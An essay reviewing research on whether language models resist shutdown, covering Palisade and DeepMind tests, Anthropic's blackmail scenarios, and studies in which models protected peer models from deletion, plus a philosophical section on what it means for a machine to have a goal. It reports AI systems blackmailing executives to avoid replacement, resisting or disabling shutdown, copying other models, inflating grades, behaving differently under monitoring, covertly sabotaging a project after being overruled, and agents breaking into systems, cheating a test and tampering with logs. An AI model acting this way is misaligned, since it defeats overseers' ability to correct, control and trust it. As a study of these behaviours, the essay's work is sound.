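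The clearer prompt also told the model to comply by continuing to request problems. In some earlier runs, the model had apparently tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which the researchers had counted as a failure. The same wording ended resistance in both o3 and o4-mini, which were each run 500 times per condition. With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might return in a modified test.

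The condition in which the model learned that it would be wiped is the most direct evidence against a strong standing preference for survival, which should have produced resistance there if anywhere. It also counts against a simple form of imitation, in which any mention of deletion prompts the model to act out a survival story. The trials in which shutdown came after the task are less decisive. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, it had nothing left to finish and no conflicting instruction, so explanations based on a push to finish and on unclear instructions both predict perfect compliance.

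Gemini's written reasoning suggested another kind of confusion. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the failures without an advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with one. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its action, but these runs make the test a poor measure of what the model would do if it took the threat to be real.

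A small replication published by BlueDot after a project sprint in December 2025 ran Palisade's test on OpenAI's o4-mini. With an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of another 100 runs.

One of Palisade's researchers replied that the group had never claimed its models had a general drive to survive. He said he and Nanda agreed that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task. The title of Palisade's paper also mentions incomplete tasks. But he disputed that clearer priorities ended the behaviour everywhere, since some models still resisted when Palisade tried similar wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's clarified prompts themselves and found them less effective than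 their own.

He also argued that a prompt that removes a behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because with enough searching one can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. The same is true of a prompt that produces a behaviour, so it matters how hard the researchers searched. Palisade says it found the resistance to shutdown on about its second attempt.

### Narrow and general reasons to keep running

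Discussing these results, Nanda distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow case, a model has a reason to prevent a shutdown because it would stop the model from completing its current task. This reason depends on the instruction and disappears once the task is done. In the general case, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, although an instruction might still override this inclination.

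An office agent sorting invoices would have a narrow reason to stay on until it had sorted the last one. If it still blocked a shutdown after that, this would suggest a general inclination to avoid shutdown. Nanda thinks narrow reasoning and instruction-following are enough to explain the results of the trials with maths problems. He concludes that these trials are no longer much evidence for a general inclination, but he doesn't claim to have ruled one out.

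A critic replied that narrow reasoning is what the theory of instrumental convergence describes. A model could work out in each session that staying on serves its present goal. Since this holds for most goals, the model would tend to protect itself in most sessions, even if it kept no goal from one session to the next. The critic also thought that explicit instructions can block the behaviour they mention but not every other harmful means to a goal.

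Nanda replied that it matters a great deal who sets the goal. If developers can give a model its goal in words, they can also tell it that obeying a shutdown always comes first, which removes its reason to resist. A goal learned in training would not change with the prompt. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether instructions will keep working on more capable models that pursue longer tasks. Tests on a few maths problems don't settle that, but they show that instructions could override whatever reasons Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had to resist shutdown in 2025.

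### Stronger goals, and no goal at all

If models resist shutdown because they are pursuing a goal, emphasising the goal should increase resistance. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested this for covert misbehaviour in general, not specifically for resistance to shutdown. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt sharply raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 74% for o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79% for Qwen3-32B and 81% for Qwen3-8B. All four are older than the latest models.

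Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a matching result from a Google DeepMind team. When prompts did not stress the goal, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage something to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The team noted that businesses almost never stress goals this way in their prompts. Both results support narrow reasoning over a standing preference as the explanation, because a standing preference should not depend so heavily on how strongly a prompt describes some other goal.

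In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several companies, each acting as an email agent in a fictional firm. The agent was given an ordinary business task, then read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down or replace it that day. The researchers had removed the less harmful options. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

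Anthropic also ran a version without an assigned goal, in which the replacement model had the same aims as the original. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive. This is evidence against explaining the blackmail solely as a push to finish an assigned task, and a conflict between two instructions doesn't explain it either. In their reasoning, some models wrote that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others expressed doubt that the new system had the same aims, and a few directly cited the importance of self-preservation. Anthropic thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

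The scenario also resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a single way out, so the model could have been imitating similar stories. Chin reports that Claude blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real, which makes it less likely that the model was simply solving a puzzle. But this doesn't rule out imitation, because a model can continue a story in which the characters believe everything is real.

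*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for self-preservation without a dramatic scenario or an unfinished task. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the model decides whether a software upgrade should go ahead, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The facts are the same in both versions, so a consistent model should give the same answer. A model with a general bias against upgrades would favour the existing system both times. The test counts it as self-preservation when the model cites the costs of switching to avoid its own replacement but dismisses equivalent costs when it is the candidate.

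Most of the models showed this inconsistency, some of them in 40% to 50% of cases. The lowest rate, 3.5%, came from a Claude Sonnet model that also did well on a test of scientific knowledge, so the bias isn't simply a by-product of capability. It was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better. That fits a weak preference for continuing to run, which would matter mainly in close cases and which DeepMind's instructions could easily have outweighed. It also fits a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns, without any such preference. The test could distinguish these explanations if the model also had to play an adviser to each system.

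Results from very small models need to be interpreted with more caution. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a small model a choice between keeping a system running and stopping it, and presented the two answers in both orders. Before any intervention, the model preferred to stop the system in about 40% of the main test cases. In some scenarios it chose to keep the system running in one order and to stop it in the other, which a settled preference would be unlikely to produce.

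In Davaripour's counts, the model was, if anything, more willing to accept its own shutdown than that of something else. Among the main test cases that his detector classified as being about shutdown, the model chose continued operation in 33 of the 68 that concerned itself and 51 of the 76 that did not.

### What models may learn from human writing

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's models had resorted to blackmail. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, either directly or through tasks meant to build skills, but they now mostly attribute it to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training examples were ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. They think that when the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic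 story and acted the way human writing had led it to expect an AI to act.

Two experiments suggest that a model being tested is partly continuing a character. In a test that invited the model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was attached more to the Claude character than to others. In the second experiment, researchers trained models on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories did not mention blackmail or imitate the tests, but training on them reduced misbehaviour. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

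Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 by the model's average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar tests | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
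| A larger set of such explained examples | About 1% |

They got the same improvement as in the last row with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The text consisted of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which is under no threat itself, gives advice.

The experiments are good evidence that what a model reads affects how it behaves in a shutdown scenario, which makes imitation a more plausible explanation. They don't show that models learned a desire to live. The same training reduced both blackmail and research sabotage, so it may have changed which methods a model will use without changing any preference for survival.

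The Next Web (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because Kutasov and colleagues say they trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, concludes that training on scenarios close to a test can suppress misbehaviour on that test without improving behaviour elsewhere.

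Researchers have also deliberately taught models self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single replies that argue against shutdown. In one reply, the model, asked whether it is alive, says that it isn't alive biologically, then explains that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown and replacement, and the trait carried over. Learning from examples is therefore enough to produce arguments for self-preservation, but this result doesn't establish whether ordinary human writing contains enough of the right examples to do the same.

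In the 2019 debate, Stuart Russell gave the example of a coffee robot that resisted shutdown without any survival instinct. He has since argued that language models acquire such an instinct by imitation. *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a talk in which he called the models "imitation humans". He said the people whose writing trains them want to stay alive, become rich and gain power, and that models imitating those people will probably end up with the same objectives. He added that we know "for a fact" that the models have a very strong self-preservation instinct, and cited the blackmail tests.

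It is reasonable to think that imitation could transmit a self-preservation objective. This would explain why a model with no assigned goal might still resist shutdown, which the coffee robot example does not. But the blackmail tests can't establish a strong instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted being wiped in all 1,000 of DeepMind's runs, and a few million words of stories or advice changed how often Claude misbehaved. If imitation does produce self-preservation, it so far looks more like a habit that depends on the situation than a drive that overrides instructions.

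### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown without being asked to. A goal of self-preservation alone would give it no obvious reason to do so. The researchers gave the model a routine job, such as grading another AI model's work or tidying the files on a server. Doing the job as instructed would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion.

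All eight models tested sometimes tried to protect another model from shutdown, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. They inflated grades, interfered with the shutdown, behaved differently when they expected monitoring, or saved a copy of the other model. The eight included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was one of the models that scored zero for blackmail.

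Protecting the other model got in the way of the assigned job, so a push to finish that job can't explain the behaviour. Song also told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing goals. This distinguishes her team's tests from those where DeepMind found that such language mattered. Berkeley RDI, the researchers' institute, says in *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that "peer-preservation" is a label for the behaviour, not a claim that models have real intentions.

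However, each model learned about its past dealings with the other one, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which could reasonably be read as a hint that the relationship was supposed to matter. Models protected each other more often after a good relationship, but they also did so after a bad one.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated parts of the study on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original results, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty.

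In the replication, the researchers then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested showed no significant difference in how much they protected the employee and the AI. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to their own kind. It fits the idea that models imitate people quite well, since people often go easy on colleagues, but the behaviour could also come from training models to be kind. The researchers say they did not establish a cause.

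Protection increased in Gemini 3 Flash when the model reasoned more before acting, but decreased in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In nearly all of the misbehaving Kimi K2.5 runs examined, the written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of a conflict with the instructions and a reason for going ahead. This weakens at least the simplest version of the explanation that the instructions were unclear, because the model had apparently identified what the user wanted.

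Berkeley RDI reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when another model was present, but rarely did so when alone. A fixed preference for staying on would not obviously depend on whether another model was present. If Gemini was acting out a story about two threatened machines, adding the second machine could change its behavior, but no test has yet varied the story while keeping everything else the same.

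### Later models and a real incident

Palisade's and DeepMind's rates come from 2025, and later models can behave differently even in the same test. The replication by the *Peer preservation in LLMs* team included one newer model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also saved copies of other models in some runs, and most of its written reasoning mentioned that this conflicted with its instructions. Varying the amount of reasoning had no consistent effect.

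In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models up to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mostly in situations that did not involve shutdown. In the main scenario closest to self-preservation, an AI research agent works on a project that will remove some of a model's internal representations of itself. The agent has objected on the model's behalf, and the project's leader has overruled the objection.

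Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly. Overruling an objection makes the instruction clear, so confusion about what the leader wanted is a poor explanation for the covert cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote most often that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against ranking models by the results.

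In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had set up a dilemma about survival. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats.

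According to Greenblatt, these efforts included trying to tamper with logs. Cheating of this kind fits a drive to finish the task, or more exactly to get a good score. Palisade suspects that training on problems with checkable answers encourages this drive for a good score. The incident also shows that agents can cause serious harm in a test that isn't about their own shutdown. Because the test wasn't about shutdown, it offers little evidence about how the agents would have responded to being shut down.

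## What counts as having a goal, and how it is tested

Palisade explains shutdown resistance as something like a drive to complete the task, and so treats a language model as having a goal. Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s about when a machine counts as having one. Some look only at the machine's behaviour, while others consider how it works inside or whether anything is at stake for it.

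Three cleaning robots show where the answers differ. They clean identical flats, and each one leaves for the dock in the hall when its charge falls below 20%.

- The *rule robot* follows a written rule to turn towards the dock's infrared beacon and drive.
- The *table robot* looks up its position and charge in a stored table, which gives one movement for each combination. A computer at the factory filled in the table by searching for the movements that would leave the most rooms clean at breakfast.
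- The *search robot* carries a floor plan and the same objective, and does the search itself before each movement.

An owner watching them on ordinary nights couldn't tell which was which.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose using only a thing's outward behaviour. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

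"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has reached a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock fails this test because its hands don't move towards any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. A gun also fails, because someone can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo passes, because homing on a target is part of how it works.

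The torpedo steers by *negative feedback*: the size of its error controls the correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour that works this way *teleological*, a word philosophers traditionally used for explanation by purposes. They then grade this behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards the place where a mouse is about to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

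The rule robot has the simplest program, but it clearly qualifies as teleological under this definition because the beacon's signal corrects its steering. The table robot fits the definition less well, since it steers towards a stored location and nothing from the dock affects its route. It is closer to the essay's example of a machine that is set to strike a luminous object but cannot sense light.

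The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition admits too much. For example, if a cleaning robot's battery dies and it rolls to a stop against the sofa, it has reached a definite relation to another object, and an observer may interpret its path as directed there. *Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's criticism in October 1950, in the same issue as Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

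The 1943 essay suggests an answer. It distinguishes active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, and this excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Requiring feedback also excludes the dead robot, because it would have rolled along the same path if someone had moved the sofa a metre to the left. A rule robot, by contrast, follows its beacon when the beacon moves.

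This narrower definition still covers thermostats, Walter's tortoises and Ashby's homeostat. I don't think that is a serious problem if the aim is to pick out machines that correct for disturbances. But the definition doesn't distinguish machines that would look for another charger when the dock has no power, which are closer to what people worry about. It also seems to leave out some human purposes, such as searching the house for a key that fell down a drain, because there is no key in the house to send any signals. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

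### Whose purpose is it?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) worried about machines whose behaviour their makers couldn't foresee. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to quantities such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest total. The learning version also searched the record of past games for weights that corresponded better to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

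Wiener's warning applied even to machines without a will. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum production, that bankrupts its owner before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Because such machines act faster than people can understand them, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put in is the one "which we really desire".

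Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the part of his reply quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from malfunctions, only what people put in comes out. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

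Samuel and Wiener could both describe the same game of checkers correctly. Samuel chose the quantities, the learning rule and the aim of winning, and the program found weights that he hadn't known. But Samuel's phrase "derived from" is broad enough to cover behavior that nobody wanted. When Russell's coffee robot blocks its off switch, it acts on a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, because blocking the switch follows from an objective that somebody gave it, even though nobody wanted the robot to do that. Samuel's claim could therefore be true of a machine that behaves just as Wiener feared.

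Samuel could answer that the fault and the remedy both still lie with the programmer, a view he held for decades. In comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He agreed with what Wiener had written in the 1950s, that the danger came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities" rather than from an independent will.

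Language models fit Samuel's description less well than his own program did. Their developers specify a training procedure, but not what a model should do with an email about its replacement. Even if everything a model produces derives from what went into it, that includes the writing of millions of people, so it would be odd to call the result the programmer's intention.

### Goals as good predictions

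The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared ways of describing a thing by how well they predict its behavior. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts two of them. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the thing will do from its construction and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if its beliefs were true. On Dennett's view, a thing has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and well.

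Treating a falling stone as if it had a goal adds nothing, because an observer who supposes that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". Orseau and colleagues add the example of a neural network that plays Go without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

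One objection is that this makes having a goal depend on who is watching. A physicist with unlimited computing power could predict every turn of a robot's wheels without mentioning a goal. Dennett replied that the physicist would miss a real pattern. If a chair blocks one route to the dock, the physicist has to start a new calculation, but the prediction that the robot will be on the dock by midnight still holds. That prediction covers thousands of routes that have nothing else in common.

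The table robot raises a harder problem for Dennett. We can predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we can predict the search robot's, yet it only looks up stored answers. Dennett can accept that both robots have goals, because his test does not depend on mechanism. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a goal has to guide behaviour from the inside. A defender of Dennett might add that stored answers work only in small worlds, because a table covering everything a person copes with would be impossibly large.

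### Bodies, feelings and stakes

Other writers think that having a goal depends on what a thing is made of or what can happen to it. The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the 1943 essay for confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of whoever fires it, and it still exists when its guidance system is off. On Jonas's account, an organism has purposes of its own because it must keep taking in and transforming matter to exist.

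One objection is that a candle flame also has to keep taking in matter to exist, yet it doesn't want anything. A defender of Jonas can point out that an organism uses what it takes in to rebuild the parts that do the taking in, while a flame burns until the wax runs out. That difference is real, but the defender still has to argue from self-maintenance to wanting. None of the cleaning robots comes close to meeting Jonas's condition, since any of them could sit on a shelf for a year and then start working again.

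*Machine wanting* (2013), by the biologist Daniel McShea, proposes that all goal-directed systems share a structure in which a smaller entity moves inside a larger field that directs it. The entity has some independence, so it can stray and then return. The paper also argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that worked by logic alone would never want anything.

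But a running program is also a physical process, not just a chain of propositions, so the point about logic may not exclude any real computer. The paper partly accepts this, allowing that a field could in principle be virtual and that an ordinary computer might therefore simulate want-driven behaviour, but it gives reasons to think physical containment works better. On that view, the rule robot, which moves through its beacon's infrared light, arguably has more of the right structure than the search robot, which plans on a stored map.

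According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that feelings arise from the need to survive, and that today's robots lack them partly because people keep the robots safe. They propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors, with internal conditions that must stay within limits. Such a robot could register a cut in its skin as a threat and start a repair. They expect it would discover its basic goals for itself and find new ways to protect itself, instead of relying on programmed responses.

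A sceptic can reply that registering damage isn't the same as feeling it. The electronic skin from Hong Kong detects its own broken patches, but there is no need to assume that it feels pain. Man and Damasio write of an "artificial equivalent of feeling", which doesn't commit them to saying that the machine would really feel. A designer would also have to choose the limits the machine tries to stay within, much as Ashby chose which variables his homeostat kept in range. Man and Damasio's proposal would deliberately give a machine something like self-preservation as a final goal. They think empathy would keep it from becoming dangerous, which Science News finds a bit optimistic.

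These accounts can disagree about the same machine. A soft robot with sensors might satisfy Man and Damasio's account but fail Jonas's test if it survives being switched off. A simulated creature in a simulated field might satisfy McShea's account without having a body. A coffee robot could fail all of them and still block its off switch. The accounts are therefore more useful for judging whether things can go well or badly *for* a machine than for predicting what it will do.

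### Why "it maximises some utility function" is too weak

Decision theory suggests a simpler definition, under which a machine has a goal if it maximises the expected value of some utility function (an objective that gives each outcome a number). Every machine meets this definition if an outcome can be a whole history of what happened.

Suppose a robot with a loose wire can only turn left (L) or right (R), and it makes two turns before its battery dies. The four possible histories are LL, LR, RL and RR. The robot happens to turn left and then right. A utility function that gives LR a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0 makes the robot a perfect maximiser, because it gets the highest possible score. If the wire had produced RR instead, a function that gives RR a score of 1 and the others 0 would have fitted just as well.

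The same trick works for any machine with a definite action in each situation. Let h be a complete history and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the machine would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise

For any machine, we can write a utility function that gives a score of 1 to whatever the machine does. Even a machine that acts at random can have a utility function, which gives every possible history the same score. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used a construction like this in 2018 to argue that consistent preferences don't by themselves make a machine goal-directed in any worrying sense.

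The claim has content only if there are limits on what the function can score. Suppose it can score only which room a robot is in at breakfast, and the robot always chooses the kitchen over the hall, the hall over the bedroom, and the bedroom over the kitchen. If these are real preferences and not ties, the kitchen must score higher than the hall, the hall higher than the bedroom, and the bedroom higher than the kitchen, which is impossible. If the function can score histories too, the contradiction disappears, because "the kitchen, when the alternative was the hall" and "the kitchen, when the alternative was the bedroom" are different outcomes and can have different scores.

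The choice of what to reward affects the arguments about survival. Turner and colleagues, for example, attach rewards to states, and their counting depends on that choice. The robot whose utility function rewards only LR gains nothing from a charger after its second turn. An owner therefore can't tell whether a machine will protect itself just from knowing that it maximises something.

Researchers use *goal-directedness* to mean the degree to which an objective explains a machine's behaviour and the machine adapts to achieve it. A useful test must require the proposed goal either to give a shorter explanation of the behaviour than rival explanations do or to predict behaviour in situations that were not used to infer the goal.

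### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They call something a *device* if an observer describes it by its responses to inputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve. In their test, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and they calculate which description better explains its path.

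1. List the possible devices. A device responds to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 280 trillion different devices.
2. List the possible agents. Each has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. It usually takes a best move towards that balloon, but sometimes makes another move by mistake.
3. Calculate how probable the observed path is under each description, and average the results separately for devices and agents, including different rates of error.
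4. Give the two groups equal odds at the start, and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

If M_A and M_D are the averages for agents and devices, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

P(agent | path) = M_A / (M_A + M_D)

Suppose there are two equally likely explanations for why a cleaning robot returns to its dock. The device explanation is that it docks when its charge is low, and the agent explanation is that it wants clean rooms. Each predicts the robot's choice correctly 90% of the time if it is true. Both predict docking on an ordinary night, so recording more of those nights doesn't change the odds. One night someone unplugs the dock, and the robot's sensors register this. The chance that the robot drives there anyway is 90% under the device explanation and 10% under the agent explanation. If the robot keeps cleaning instead, the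 odds move from even to 9 to 1 for the agent explanation, and a second such night makes them 81 to 1.

The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
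| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | Agent, if goals can change | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow path to a balloon had stronger odds of being an agent's than the direct one, because it had more steps to test and the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. The path that switched balloons looked like an agent's only after the researchers allowed goals to change occasionally. When they assumed one fixed goal for the whole path, the device explanation was far better.

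Two of the device verdicts are weaker than the odds make them look. The test assumes that every path comes from a listed device or a listed agent, so it has to classify the random path as one or the other, even though neither explains it well. And "avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals, so the test couldn't classify the wall-follower as an agent with that goal. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to describe the wall-follower that way, but think the description loses its appeal once someone offers the simple rule. A robot that was trying to avoid damage could also be classified as a device if the experimenter listed only rooms to clean as its possible goals.

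The choice of devices also matters. Orseau and colleagues consider counting any computer program as a device, with each extra bit of length halving its starting weight. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, as the search robot's does. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the planner's fixed length to the program, so no amount of observation can raise the odds in favour of "agent" above a certain limit. They suggest also penalising programs for computing time, which weakens this effect. They accept that every physical system fits both descriptions, and that the probability of each depends on the observer's background knowledge.

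### Changing what actions do

In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. An experimenter first lists the relevant variables, such as the robot's movement, its position and the number of clean rooms, and then identifies the mechanism that determines each one. For example, the floor plan and the wiring of the wheels determine how a movement changes the robot's position. The experimenter then alters one of these mechanisms, gives the system a chance to adapt, and checks whether its policy changes.

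A simple version of the test is to swap the wires to the robot's two wheels. The rule robot tries to turn left towards its beacon, swings right instead, and tries to turn left even harder. Ashby's autopilot with crossed ailerons fails in the same way. A search robot that updates its world model would learn that the "left" command now turns it right, and would choose the opposite command. By this test only the search robot is an agent, even though both robots steered to the dock perfectly before the swap.

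Whether the table robot adapts depends on whether the factory computer counts as part of the system. Alone in the flat, the robot keeps using table entries that no longer work. But if the factory computer repeats its search with the new wiring, it produces a different table, so the two together adapt. Similarly, a trained policy may change only if somebody trains it again.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offered a number instead of a verdict. They start from a proposed utility function and measure how much better it predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. A perfect maximiser would be too strict a comparison, so they use a family of imperfect ones, in which better actions are more probable:

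p(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best one dominates. The score uses whichever β fits best. With n available actions, and counting in bits, it is

goal-directedness = max over β of E[ log₂ p(a | s) − log₂(1/n) ]

A robot that chooses between two actions and always takes the better one scores 1 bit per decision. If it takes the better one 90% of the time, it scores about 0.53 bits, and at 50% it scores 0. If the actions make no difference to the outcome, the function can't predict anything and the score is also 0.

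Suppose half of a robot's low-battery nights come when rooms are still dirty, and half when every room is clean and nothing later counts. The rule robot docks on all of them. The search robot docks on the dirty nights, and on the clean nights, when docking and stopping score the same, it docks half the time. Two possible objectives then get these scores per decision:

| | Clean rooms | Charge |
|---|---|---|
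| Rule robot | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Search robot | 0.5 bits | 0.19 bits |

Comparing scores within each row shows that "charge" fits the rule robot best and "clean rooms" fits the search robot best. Comparing scores between rows is misleading, because the rule robot gets the highest score in the table although it has no stored objective, and the search robot loses points only because its objective allowed either action on half the nights. The score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, as Dennett would want, not what produces the behaviour. It also depends on limiting which utility functions are allowed, since one that scores whole histories could again fit any robot perfectly.

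### Measuring goals in language models

A language model may fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. They tested each model on subtasks to estimate its capabilities, then measured how fully it used them on a larger task. Suppose the subtask results imply that a model could solve 80% of the problems, random choices would solve 20%, and the model solves 50%. The model is then using half of its ability beyond chance.

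Most of the models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the measure of goal-directedness was distinct from performance and carried over between tasks. This distinction helps interpret shutdown experiments, because a model that fails to prevent its own shutdown might simply have failed to find the command to stop it.

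Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, by giving it a text map of a grid and having it move one cell at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. A search program worked out the best route for comparison. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. Performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped its start and goal, so the model's success doesn't seem to come from a habit such as drifting towards one corner.

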